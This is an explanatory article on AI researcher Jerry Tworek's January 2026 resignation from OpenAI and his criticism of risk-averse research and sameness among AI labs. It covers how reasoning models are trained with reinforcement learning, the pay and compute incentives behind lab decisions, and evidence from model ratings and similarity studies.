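# Jerry Tworek's criticism of OpenAI and of sameness among AI labs after he left in January 2026

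## Tworek's work at OpenAI and the rise of reasoning models, 2019 to 2025

Jerry Tworek is a Polish AI researcher who spent almost seven years at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. He led its research on reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. He resigned on 5 January 2026. In interviews that month he said that risky research had become hard to do at OpenAI, that Google had caught up because OpenAI stumbled, and that the large AI labs were all building nearly the same thing. Senior people often leave AI companies, and many complain, but Tworek's criticism drew more attention than most because he had led OpenAI's last big change of direction, which its rivals adopted within months.

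### From trading to robots and code

Tworek studied applied mathematics at the University of Warsaw. His staff-directory profile on The Org, *Jerry Tworek*, lists a bachelor's degree in 2012 and a master's in 2013, with internships at Google and JP Morgan along the way. One chapter of a 2025 podcast with him is titled "Dropping out of School", which seems to conflict with that record. He then went into finance, spending five years in Amsterdam designing futures trading strategies, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Loses Key Reasoning Leader Jerry Tworek* (2026), which cites a Chinese outlet. That work drew him towards reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a program tries things and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well.

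Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, according to the programme notes for Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), his first interview after leaving. That number is probably low, since OpenAI said it had around 100 staff that March. Either way, it was a small research lab, and its projects look odd next to what the company sells now. The earliest work listed on *Jerry Tworek's Homepage* is a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. The team trained a neural network in a computer simulation of the hand, then used it to control a real one. Tworek credits himself with one of the core breakthroughs. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the project took years and had no commercial motive, only the aim of demonstrating what machine learning could do.

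Tworek moved from robots to computer code, starting OpenAI's research into training language models on code. He writes that he carried out every stage of the research behind the model in GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers released in June 2021. OpenAI released Codex, a version for outside developers, in August. Some of the same ideas went into a paper on solving school maths problems, in which a second model learned to judge whether a proposed solution was right. His team's work on programming then contributed to ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. This account comes from Tworek's own homepage, which may overstate his part, but The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* gives him much the same roles.

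### What is inside a language model

The models Tworek worked on after the robot hand were built in much the same way as the ones he later criticised. A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The numbers by which the network multiplies are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, but they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. This limitation led to Tworek's later interest in continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

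The architecture determines which computations the network performs and how they connect. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. In the sentence "Anna gave Piotr the keys because she was leaving," the network needs information from "Anna" to process "she". For each word, a transformer computes how much to draw from each of the words before it, mixes that information in, and repeats this through many layers. During training it can do this for every word of a text at once, which suits the specialised chips AI runs on and is a large part of why labs could make these models so big.

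The first stage of making a language model is pre-training. The model receives a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training then adjusts its weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and much of how people argue and write programs.

Progress by this route takes a lot of compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. McGrew says a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the compute used, so if one step of improvement takes ten times the original amount, the next step of the same size takes a hundred times that original amount. He says a big pre-training run occupies a whole data centre for months, and the next run has to wait for a bigger data centre, which takes years to build.

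### How RL turns it into a reasoning model

Pre-training also doesn't teach a model how to work through a problem. McGrew's example is multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do with a scratch pad but not instantly in their heads. Early language models had to answer immediately. They also couldn't learn the scratch work by imitation, because people mostly publish the finished answer and leave out their false starts, so a model would have to discover useful intermediate steps for itself.

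RL makes that possible. OpenAI disclosed only the outline of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, so this example shows the general method, not OpenAI's exact one. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The pre-trained model writes out eight attempts. In six of them, it adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 and gets 53. In the other two, it also subtracts the 6 numbers that were counted twice (15, 30, 45 and so on) and gets 47. A program checks only the final number, giving 1 point for 47 and 0 for anything else.

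The average score is 0.25. In one common version of the method, training then changes the weights to make the two correct attempts, each 0.75 above the average, more probable and the six wrong ones, each 0.25 below it, less probable. Nobody has to explain double counting to the model, because over many problems, habits like going back to check for it appear more often in the correct attempts and so they spread. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the OpenAI post that introduced o1, similarly reports that through RL the model learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change approach when one was not working. The written-out working is called a chain of thought.

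The method needs problems whose answers a person or program can check. Noam Brown, one of the o1 researchers, talks in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* about the gap between producing a solution and recognising one. A Sudoku is hard to fill in but easy to check, so thinking longer helps, whereas it won't help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan to name it.

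o1 mattered beyond its maths results because its scores rose smoothly with the compute used for RL and the compute used for thinking when it answered. Both could be increased without waiting for the next data centre. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o, the model OpenAI used for comparison, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem. (A table in the same post puts GPT-4o's single-attempt score at 9.3%.) These results are now dated. In 2025 the small model o4-mini scored 99.5% on that year's AIME when it could run Python code, though OpenAI warned against comparing this result with scores obtained without tools. The company has since marked o1 as deprecated.

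Before its release, OpenAI called o1 "Strawberry" internally (Metz, 2024), and Q* before that. Its successor, o3, followed in April 2025. McGrew thought the most interesting difference was that o3 could use tools in the middle of its chain of thought. The team had wanted this while training o1, but it was hard to build and took another six months.

### Credit and titles

Tworek led the research on o1, but the Chinese press's name for him, the "Father of Reasoning Models", leaves out the large group he led, which included several people senior to him. OpenAI's credits for o1 name 21 "foundational contributors", among them Brown and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. They also name seven people under "leadership", of whom only Tworek is listed as "overall". Some reports say he led the deployment of GPT-5 too, but on his homepage Tworek claims only that GPT-5's reasoning model draws heavily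 on o3.

It is also unclear when Tworek, who joined as a research scientist, became vice president of research. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years*, dates the promotion to 2022, but neither the o1 credits nor the homepage confirms this, and the homepage, which has entries up to August 2025, still calls him "a research lead". He held the title by October 2025, when The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025) introduced him as OpenAI's VP of Research.

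### A bet that could have failed

RL involves a trade-off between exploitation, which means repeating the best move found so far, and exploration, which means trying unknown moves. A program that only exploits may never find a better move, but most of what it tries when exploring will be worse. A lab with a fixed amount of compute faces the same trade-off. In the early 2020s a larger pre-training run would fairly predictably yield a better model, while chips used for an untested method might yield nothing.

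Reasoning research was on the exploring side of that choice. McGrew dates the start of serious work to 2021, three years before a product. RL was out of fashion by then. Brown remembers many researchers losing faith in it after GPT-3 succeeded without it. A lot of the early research "didn't actually pan out", he says, though OpenAI's leaders kept funding it through the setbacks. His colleague Hunter Lightman had joined a small team called MathGen. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* recounts that the team was quietly teaching models to do competition maths while ChatGPT took off. Lightman had doubts for a long time. He lost them when a model trained with the new method beat every specialised maths system the team had built, and he read in its working that it had noticed it was stuck, stepped back and looked for another route. He had not expected a next-word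 predictor to do that.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called reasoning "a very unpopular bet" in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Existing methods were working well, and people asked why the company should invest in anything else. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), an unsigned summary of a later interview, Tworek said that OpenAI committed to reasoning models before there was any real market for them, that o1 was mainly good at puzzles, and that practical use came with o3 and its tools.

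McGrew's account differs on one point, because he says the roadmap was "fairly obvious internally" as early as 2020, when OpenAI was already experimenting with letting models compute for longer before answering. Both accounts can be true, since people can agree that a direction is promising and still disagree about when to fund it and which other projects should give up resources. All of these people were also speaking after the project had succeeded, and no podcast episodes cover the bets from the same years that failed.

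Tworek had seen OpenAI support an uncertain idea for years, so he had a standard to judge it by when he later said such work had become difficult there. But his project had powerful supporters. Sutskever worked on it directly, and Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who would run OpenAI's research by 2025, helped lead the project. The episode is evidence that risky research could thrive at OpenAI when the company's leaders believed in it, but it is weaker evidence of how an idea without such backing would have fared, even in the early years.

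### From lab to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, the year Tworek arrived, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba helped set up its commercial arm, OpenAI LP, according to Poland Weekly's *Wojciech Zaręba, co-founder of OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT brought a larger change, and according to the Stellar Moments summary, Tworek knew of nobody inside the company who had predicted how fast it would spread.

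In October 2025 a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. The following year, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discussed whether having a billion users might be a disadvantage.

By late 2025, Chen's research staff of about 500 was a small part of an organisation of thousands. His Core Memory interviewer suggested that OpenAI now had product lines much like those of Microsoft or Google, and that research budgets at such companies tend to shrink as they grow. Chen disagreed. He said OpenAI was still at its core "a pure AI research company", and that money would come easily to a lab that wins at research. The interview came out on 1 December 2025, the month Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and five weeks before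 Tworek resigned.

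## The resignation and the January 2026 interviews: why he said risky research had become hard

Tworek announced his resignation on 5 January 2026 in a memo to colleagues and then in a post on X, according to Wang's *OpenAI loses key research leader Jerry Tworek after seven-year tenure*. He wrote that he wanted to "explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Most reports quoted little else, but the longer quotation in Inshorts' *OpenAI's RL VP quits to do research* shows that these words came from a clause beginning with "while" and that the main clause called OpenAI "a special company". Panda adds that he called the decision emotionally difficult and credited the company with making history.

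In that sentence Tworek didn't name the research he had in mind or blame anyone for the difficulty, so journalists interpreted it themselves. The Decoder read it as a criticism of Sam Altman's emphasis on products and revenue. Panda wrote that Tworek's research plans didn't fit OpenAI's current priorities. Tworek gave his reasons in two podcast interviews later that month.

### The two interviews

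Ashlee Vance, a technology journalist, and his co-host Kylie Robison recorded the earlier interview in the studio of their podcast, Core Memory, about a week after Tworek quit. Podcast listings date the episode to 22 January, though one news report calls it a Wednesday episode, which would make it the 21st. The episode lasts an hour and 17 minutes and is the source of nearly all his reported remarks about working conditions at OpenAI. The conversation was friendly, and in the episode notes the hosts call themselves longtime fans of Tworek and bill the episode as his "not-so-formal exit interview".

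The other interview, with the investor Jacob Effron on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, came out on 29 January. Tworek had talked to Core Memory mainly about what made him want to leave OpenAI, but he talked to Effron more about what today's models lack. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reported from the Effron interview that he had left to work on that problem.

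The two accounts are consistent, since continual learning is the kind of uncertain project that he said was hard to pursue. But they also mean that he had a particular project in mind when he made his general complaint about risky research. Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* excerpts a February report in which anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders had refused him more compute and staff for that project.

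### How strongly he put it

The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, a report on the Core Memory episode, gives the strongest version of Tworek's complaint, that risky fundamental research is "no longer possible" at a company like OpenAI, where metrics such as user growth take priority. This wording is the journalist's, and the article doesn't present it as a quotation. Business Insider's *OpenAI's recently departed VP of research calls Google's comeback 'OpenAI's fumble'* (2026) quotes milder words from Tworek himself in the same episode. He said that certain things were "just hard to do" in a company competing in an "extremely, extremely brutal and demanding race" for the best AI model. The hosts' notes also say he found it "hard" to keep doing high-risk work.

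Tworek's claim that risky research is hard at OpenAI is about how often such projects get approval and resources, and how much effort it takes to win them. Outsiders can't easily check this, though a single counterexample would refute a claim that such research was impossible. He also used the word "hard" in the memo, two weeks before the episode came out, so it wasn't a slip in conversation.

The reports also differ on user growth. According to Business Insider, Tworek said that "all major AI companies" were under pressure to show user growth and pay for their chips while also competing to have the best model. In The Decoder's version, OpenAI in particular puts user growth above research. Tworek may well believe that too, but neither outlet quotes him saying it. He is more tentative in Business Insider's quote, saying that the pressure "does affect somehow your appetite for risk". OpenAI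 did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

### The race for the best model

Tworek's main explanation was competition. He told Core Memory that how much risk a company will accept depends on its wish not to fall behind.

Much of the difficulty comes from the release schedule. Both of Stellar Moments' summaries describe labs under pressure to release a better model every quarter, and the one on Unsupervised Learning says they do it largely by adding compute and collecting new training data in areas where the last model did badly. That work has a good chance of improving the next release, while a new architecture has almost none and may never improve any release. On a quarterly schedule, a lab has to keep a project like OpenAI's reasoning work, which took three years to become a product, going through about twelve releases without it contributing to any of them, and each time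 someone can point out that the project's chips would have made the current model better.

Yet the reasoning project survived, though for nearly two of those years ChatGPT was already on the market and labs were racing to compete. Competition can even favour risky work. A lab that expects to lose with existing methods gives up little by trying another, and a new method that works can put a lab ahead of its competitors for months, as o1 did for OpenAI.

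The explanation is more convincing as a claim about what changed after 2022. A company with a comfortable lead can support projects that might produce results in three years. By December 2025 OpenAI was in its "code red" over Google, which gave it good reason to assign its best people and most of its computing chips to the next release. Tworek's remark about not falling behind fits this reading, although he was describing AI companies in general.

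### The cost of chips

Training and running large models takes enormous numbers of GPUs, the specialised chips that supply most of a lab's compute. AI companies commit money to them long before the revenue arrives, and they have to persuade investors that it will. In The Decoder's paraphrase, Tworek said that companies must constantly show strength to keep their users and justify what they spend on GPUs. Running experiments also leaves fewer GPUs for serving customers, and testing unusual ideas leaves fewer research GPUs for training the next model.

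Large experiments are also expensive. In the Unsupervised Learning interview, according to Stellar Moments, Tworek compared their cost to that of Hollywood films and said it takes courage to propose something different with so much at stake. He also suspected that continual learning could only be studied properly at a large scale. If so, only a few rich labs can do this research, and they have the most customers to keep and the biggest chip bills.

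He described the obstacle in more detail in August 2026, when he was running his own company, Core Automation. Xu Chao's *前OpenAI研究副总裁* ("Former OpenAI vice president of research"), a Chinese report with a partial transcript, attributes the failure to replace the transformer to the effort and resources that trial and error required. The code for a new architecture was very hard to write, and even if the design worked in a small test, the researcher still had to win approval for the compute and people to try it at a larger size. The larger test was needed because many methods that look promising on small models stop helping on big ones.

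OpenAI's side comes from Mark Chen's appearance on Core Memory a few weeks before Tworek resigned. According to the episode's introduction, Chen helps rank some 300 research projects and decide which ones get compute. The research staff numbered about 500, fewer than two people per project on average, so starting a small project can't have been very difficult. But these figures don't show how many of the projects were risky, or how evenly the compute was spread. A lab could run 290 small experiments and still give nearly all its chips to the other ten projects. Chen and Tworek could both be right if projects were easy to start at OpenAI but hard to scale up.

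### Team boundaries

Tworek also blamed the way large labs divide their work. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying that organisation charts now determine what research is possible, because each team has defined responsibilities and research across teams is difficult. Stellar Moments' summary of the Core Memory episode attributes to him the phrase "shipping your org chart", an old software industry joke about products whose parts mirror the departments that built them. The summary agrees with The Decoder on the substance, but its wording is unreliable. For example, it misreports Ilya Sutskever as saying that the age of research is ending, when he had said that research was coming back as the age of scaling ended.

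Continual learning offers a hypothetical example of how this could happen. Suppose a researcher wants a model that adjusts its own weights after each day's work with users. The pre-training team may have to change how it builds the underlying model. The RL team has to find a way to tell which conversations went well. Engineers who run the model for customers have to cope with weights that keep changing, and safety testers have to approve a model that will be slightly different the next day. All of these teams have their own work to finish for the next release, and nobody will blame them if the new project never happens. In 2019, the researcher could have talked to everyone involved at OpenAI in an afternoon. According to the Stellar Moments summary, Tworek recalled that he could move between research directions in the early days, and that the work became more specialised as the company grew.

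Some of this is a result of size. Five hundred researchers can't coordinate through casual conversation, and clear responsibilities at least ensure that somebody looks after each part of the model. Boundaries between teams can also protect odd ideas. OpenAI's MathGen team might have got less done in the first years of ChatGPT if everyone had been free to borrow its people.

Leaders can also reorganise teams much more easily than they can end a race with Google. As a vice president, Tworek was better placed than almost anyone to ask for such a change. If even he couldn't get people from several teams to work together, either the boundaries between teams were very rigid or the company's leaders didn't want the project enough to change them. His reported remarks don't show which.

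### High pay and the fear of failure

The fourth explanation is about individual researchers. Tworek called pay in AI "pretty crazy these days", and Fortune (2026) mentions reports that Meta had been offering AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions. According to The Decoder, Tworek argued that people with so much to lose avoid risking their jobs and go after short-term successes. Stellar Moments' summary adds the fear of a bad performance cycle, the regular review that affects an employee's pay and prospects.

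Much of this pay comes as shares that vest, which means that the employee comes to own them in stages, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. This could discourage risk. Suppose a researcher has $5 million of unvested shares, and her chance of losing her job before they vest is 5% on a safe project and 15% on a risky one. The risky project costs her $500,000 more in expectation than the safe one (0.10 × $5 million).

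If the risky project has a one-in-ten chance of success, success would have to bring her an extra $5 million to make up for that cost. A colleague with $200,000 of unvested shares faces an expected cost of only $20,000, so an extra $200,000 for success would be enough. The better-paid researcher therefore has far more reason to turn down the same project.

If a rival would replace 80% of the shares she lost by dismissal, the expected cost falls from $500,000 to $100,000. A strong researcher could reasonably hope for that while Meta was making such offers. Managers can also shrink or remove the 10-point difference by not punishing people for sensible projects that fail.

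Wealth can also make people bolder. Vested shares are safe, and someone with $10 million in the bank can risk annoying her boss. The fear should therefore be strongest among recent recruits with large unvested grants, and weaker among people who have been at a company for years. Tworek left after almost seven years without announcing where he was going next.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI recently changed one of the rules that affect this calculation by abolishing a waiting period on new employees' shares. Suppose a recruit has $4 million of shares that vest in equal monthly amounts over four years, and that under the old rule she received nothing if she left within six months. (These numbers are also invented.) If the company dismissed her after five months, she would have left with nothing under the old rule, but would now keep about $417,000 and lose the remaining $3.6 million or so.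 The new rule gives people more security in their first months, when they may be most anxious to prove themselves, but it does little for anyone with several years of vesting ahead. The Decoder suggests that competition for staff was the likely motive and that more risk-taking could be a side effect.

The pay argument also doesn't explain Tworek's own case very well. If it did, he would have been reluctant to propose risky work, but he was keen to do it, and a list of 300 projects doesn't suggest that OpenAI was short of proposals in general. A shortage of compute, or leaders who wanted it used for something else, would explain his difficulty more directly. Pay may still have affected the colleagues he needed, because anyone he asked to leave a team working on the next release and join a risky project would have had to consider a sum like the one above.

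### The remark about advertising

Core Memory's hosts also asked Tworek about advertising in ChatGPT. He replied, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models." The Decoder took this as a sign of the disconnect between research and commerce at OpenAI, and as support for rumours of a growing rift.

That is a lot to infer from one sentence. Tworek didn't criticise the advertising, and a researcher who was happy with it could have given the same answer. He seems to have regarded such decisions as other people's business, which suggests how specialised the company had become since 2019 but doesn't show a rift. Advertising could even help researchers, since the income might pay for the chips that Tworek said companies were struggling to justify. Evidence that OpenAI had moved staff or compute from research to advertising would be a better sign of conflict, but neither The Decoder nor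 Business Insider reports him saying that it had.

### What he gave OpenAI credit for

According to Stellar Moments, Tworek also praised OpenAI in the Unsupervised Learning interview for betting early on reasoning models, releasing ChatGPT, and committing a huge amount of compute to GPT-4 when it did, although that commitment meant giving up other things.

Describing the origins of the reasoning bet in the August interview, Tworek recalled Sutskever telling a staff meeting in early 2019 that the way to AGI was to train a huge generative model on all the data they could get, then train it further with RL. When OpenAI began training GPT-3, Tworek's first thought was how to use RL on it. The original Codex came out of those experiments, but for a long time the team made no great gains and couldn't get the method to scale. Compute was scarce, and a project couldn't get more chips without showing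 results that it needed those chips to produce.

In Tworek's account, a decision by Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, broke the deadlock. RL had begun to show faint signs of working, and Pachocki told him that they now had the GPUs and that he should try to scale it up. The team was so excited that it put in three times the effort, he said, and the results brought more momentum. Xu's report doesn't date this conversation, but the chips came before anyone could be sure the method would work at a large scale. So even Tworek's best example of risky research at OpenAI needed a senior backer early on.

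Tworek's admiration for Anthropic also complicates his criticism. In the Core Memory interview, he praised its focus and how much it had done with less compute and a smaller team than OpenAI had. But a focused lab has to turn down most of the side projects its researchers suggest, including some good ones. His praise for the bets on GPT-4 and reasoning suggests that he doesn't object to a lab putting most of its resources behind one idea, as long as the idea is sometimes an unproven one. OpenAI's leaders could reply that they were still making such bets in late 2025 but hadn't picked his.

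## The claim that the large AI labs all build the same thing

Tworek told Core Memory that taking his research to a rival lab wouldn't have helped him much. In Stellar Moments' summary of the episode, he is "extremely, extremely sad" that all the labs "are trying to do the same thing", and says that anyone whose research departs from the machine-learning mainstream has "almost nowhere to do it".

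The Decoder paraphrases Tworek as saying that the labs are all optimising the transformer, that their products barely differ, and that most users can't tell the best models apart. Stellar Moments adds that the labs train models the same way, with pre-training on internet text, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer), and more and more compute. The complaint therefore covers architecture, training, products and jobs, and Tworek could be right about some of these and wrong about others. The claim that 99.9% of users fail to distinguish the models in blind tests appears only in Stellar Moments' paraphrase, which doesn't identify any test, so "most users" is safer.

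Tworek named three exceptions, people who had different ideas and were working outside the large labs: the game programmer John Carmack, Ilya Sutskever and Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. He also didn't think sameness was always a mistake. He suggested that Meta was building models much like those of other labs so that it could put them into products no other company had, which might suit the owner of the world's largest social network.

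### Why airliners look alike

Jacob Effron asked Tworek about this convergence on Unsupervised Learning. According to Stellar Moments, Tworek answered that commercial airliners all look the same too. He said economics pushes every lab towards similar work, because each has to offer the best model at the lowest price and its customers can switch whenever they like. The episode's description on Brapodd, a Swedish podcast directory, also mentions economic forces as his explanation.

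The transformer has advantages similar to those of the standard airliner, a tube with swept wings and two engines underneath. That design keeps down the cost of flying each seat, which airlines care a great deal about, and airports, pilots and mechanics are used to it. Engineers have studied blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wings form one surface, for decades because they might burn much less fuel, but a manufacturer would have to spend billions before it knew whether airlines would buy one. Chips, software and engineers' habits have likewise grown up around the transformer, so a new architecture has to be good enough to justify changing those as well.

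A defender of the labs could also use the airliner comparison. Airliners look alike partly because manufacturers tried other shapes and settled on a very good one. If the transformer is also close to the best available design, the labs are right to share it. Tworek thinks the industry is stuck at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse even though a very different one would be better. The economic argument doesn't show which view is correct, because competition would lead the labs to build similar systems in either case.

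Easy switching is simpler to check. In *One LLM to rule them all?*, a podcast episode recorded in May 2025, Benzell and Fradkin discussed Fradkin's working paper on how quickly new models win market share and how apps often use several models at once. An app that already has two suppliers can easily move its business between them. But an app may also pay for several models because each is better at part of the work, in which case they aren't really interchangeable.

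### Two labs and a prisoner's dilemma

Stellar Moments' summary describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than they could have been. The term may not have been Tworek's own. The summary gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented. Two labs each choose between exploiting (here, improving the transformer) and exploring (trying something fundamentally different). Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

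| | Lab B exploits | Lab B explores |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A exploits** | 5, 5 | 7, 2 |
| **Lab A explores** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If lab B exploits, lab A gets 5 by exploiting and 2 by exploring. If B explores, A gets 7 by exploiting and 6 by exploring. Whatever B does, A does better by exploiting, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore exploit and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had explored.

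The result depends on the 2 and the 7. While a lab explores alone, its ordinary models fall behind and customers leave for the rival. If it finds something, the rival copies it before the lab can earn much from it.

That assumes breakthroughs spread quickly. Yet in the same interview Tworek argued that it matters who makes the next one. He said OpenAI's early start in pre-training, and later in large-scale RL, gave it advantages that compounded, much as some countries' early leads in chip manufacturing did. He accepted that ideas spread, but said "the lead can be a very, very powerful thing".

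Suppose he is right, and a lasting lead raises the lone explorer's payoff from 2 to 8 while the rival, stuck behind, drops from 7 to 3. A then does better by exploring whether B exploits (8 versus 5) or explores (6 versus 3), so the dilemma disappears. If the explorer gets 8 but the rival still gets 7, perhaps because it serves different customers, the stable outcome is one lab exploring and the other exploiting. The explorer would fall to 5 by switching, and the rival would fall to 6.

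Most exploration fails, though. If a lone explorer gets 2 when it fails and 12 when it succeeds and keeps its lead, it can expect 2 + 10*p*, where *p* is the probability of success. That is more than the 5 from exploiting only if *p* is above 30%, and nobody proposing a new architecture could honestly promise odds that good. If success brought 102, a chance of just over 3% would be enough.

Tworek can believe both that leads last and that labs won't explore, as long as breakthroughs are rare and the prize isn't enormous. But then the obstacle is the low chance of success, which a lab with no rivals would also face, so "prisoner's dilemma" is the wrong name for it. He seems to have had this difficulty in mind too. According to Stellar Moments, he said the tension between exploring and exploiting has "no real solution", because nobody knows what the untried options are worth.

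### How fast ideas spread

Reasoning models spread quickly. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of comparable strength whose weights anyone could download. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, said he didn't expect any company to have technology that no other company had, because researchers change jobs so often. He thought budgets and hardware would separate the labs. He also said that Kimi, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, used the same architecture as DeepSeek's model.

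Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training (the stages after pre-training) at the Allen Institute for AI, agreed that ideas flow "pretty freely" between labs. He put more weight on effort and culture, which don't spread along with the ideas, and mentioned Anthropic's heavy bet on coding. He also expected any new paradigm to come from OpenAI, because its researchers had repeatedly turned new ideas into working products such as o1, the research assistant Deep Research and the video generator Sora. Tworek had just left because he thought such ideas had become hard to pursue there. Lambert was judging OpenAI from outside by its released products, which may reflect decisions made years earlier.

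Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reports that OpenAI has since abandoned video generation and is concentrating on its core language models. Brockman said of text models, "it is going to go to AGI", without defining the term in that remark. Tworek complained about this kind of concentration, but it doesn't have to come from fear of competitors, because someone who believes that language models will lead to AGI has little reason to fund another approach.

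In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with frontier models of roughly equal ability, which overtake each other every few weeks. He knows of no mechanism that would give one of them a lead the others could never match. Windows had one, because more users attracted more developers, whose programs attracted more users. Like Tworek, Evans compares AI with airliners, but he uses the comparison to explain why there might be few labs rather than why they might have few designs. Each generation of plane was harder and more expensive to build, until only Boeing and Airbus remained at the front.

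Evans allows that a breakthrough, "most obviously" continual learning, could change this. A model that learned from its users might improve faster the more users it had, and OpenAI had more than anyone. If so, the kind of research Tworek wanted to do had an unusually good chance of producing a lasting lead.

### What blind votes can show

On the website Arena, visitors type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. If one model is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of the votes between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a tie as half a vote for each. A 20-point lead gives about 53%, and a 50-point lead about 57%.

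The ratings in the table come from Arena's list of the best models at each price in the second half of 2026. The list leaves out many strong models, including OpenAI's best, that cost more than an equally good rival. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Developer | Rating | Price per million tokens | Expected vote share for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1506 | $40 | |
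| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 1500 | $3.50 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 1493 | $3 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 1475 | $0.21 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Alibaba | 1382 | $0.16 | 67% |
| Mistral Small (January 2025) | Mistral | 1274 | $0.07 | 79% |

Tworek has a good case for everyday requests. Claude Fable 5 costs about 190 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash, yet visitors can be expected to prefer the cheaper model's answer 46 times in 100. But these votes seem to be a crude measure of how much models differ. The small model from January 2025 in the last row still wins a fifth of the time, probably because many requests are too easy to show what a better model can do.

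The labs' scores differ more on harder tests. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder a 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from difficult tasks. These models are newer than the pair in the table, and Meta's score doesn't cover its more capable version, Muse Wonder Full. Even so, a 21-point gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that the labs' products barely differ.

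The gap between the leading labs can also be very small. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three, both at roughly a third of Fable's cost per task. The size of the gap depends largely on which labs one compares and which released a model most recently.

Another problem with using votes to test Tworek's claim is that they measure which answer people prefer, and people can split evenly between two models they can tell apart. A direct test would show someone a sample of one model's writing and ask which of two unlabelled answers came from the same model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave software a similar task in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, training a classifier to tell whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20%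 for guessing.

People who use the models all day notice differences too. Lambert told Fridman that he used GPT-5.2 to look up papers, Gemini for quick explanations and Claude for code. Most people use them far less. Evans cites OpenAI data showing that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. The claim that "most users can't tell" may well be true, but largely because they ask for little that would reveal a difference.

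### Similar answers and shared mistakes

Three studies from 2025 compared what the models produce. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that had no single right answer. They chose 100 of these and had each model answer each one 50 times. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

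To measure this, the researchers used software that turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers, then calculated how close the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, scored 0.81 with each other. A model's own answers to the same request were also similar, averaging above 0.8 on 79% of the requests. So part of the resemblance between labs comes from each model giving a narrow range of answers.

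*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing among the wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to share more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

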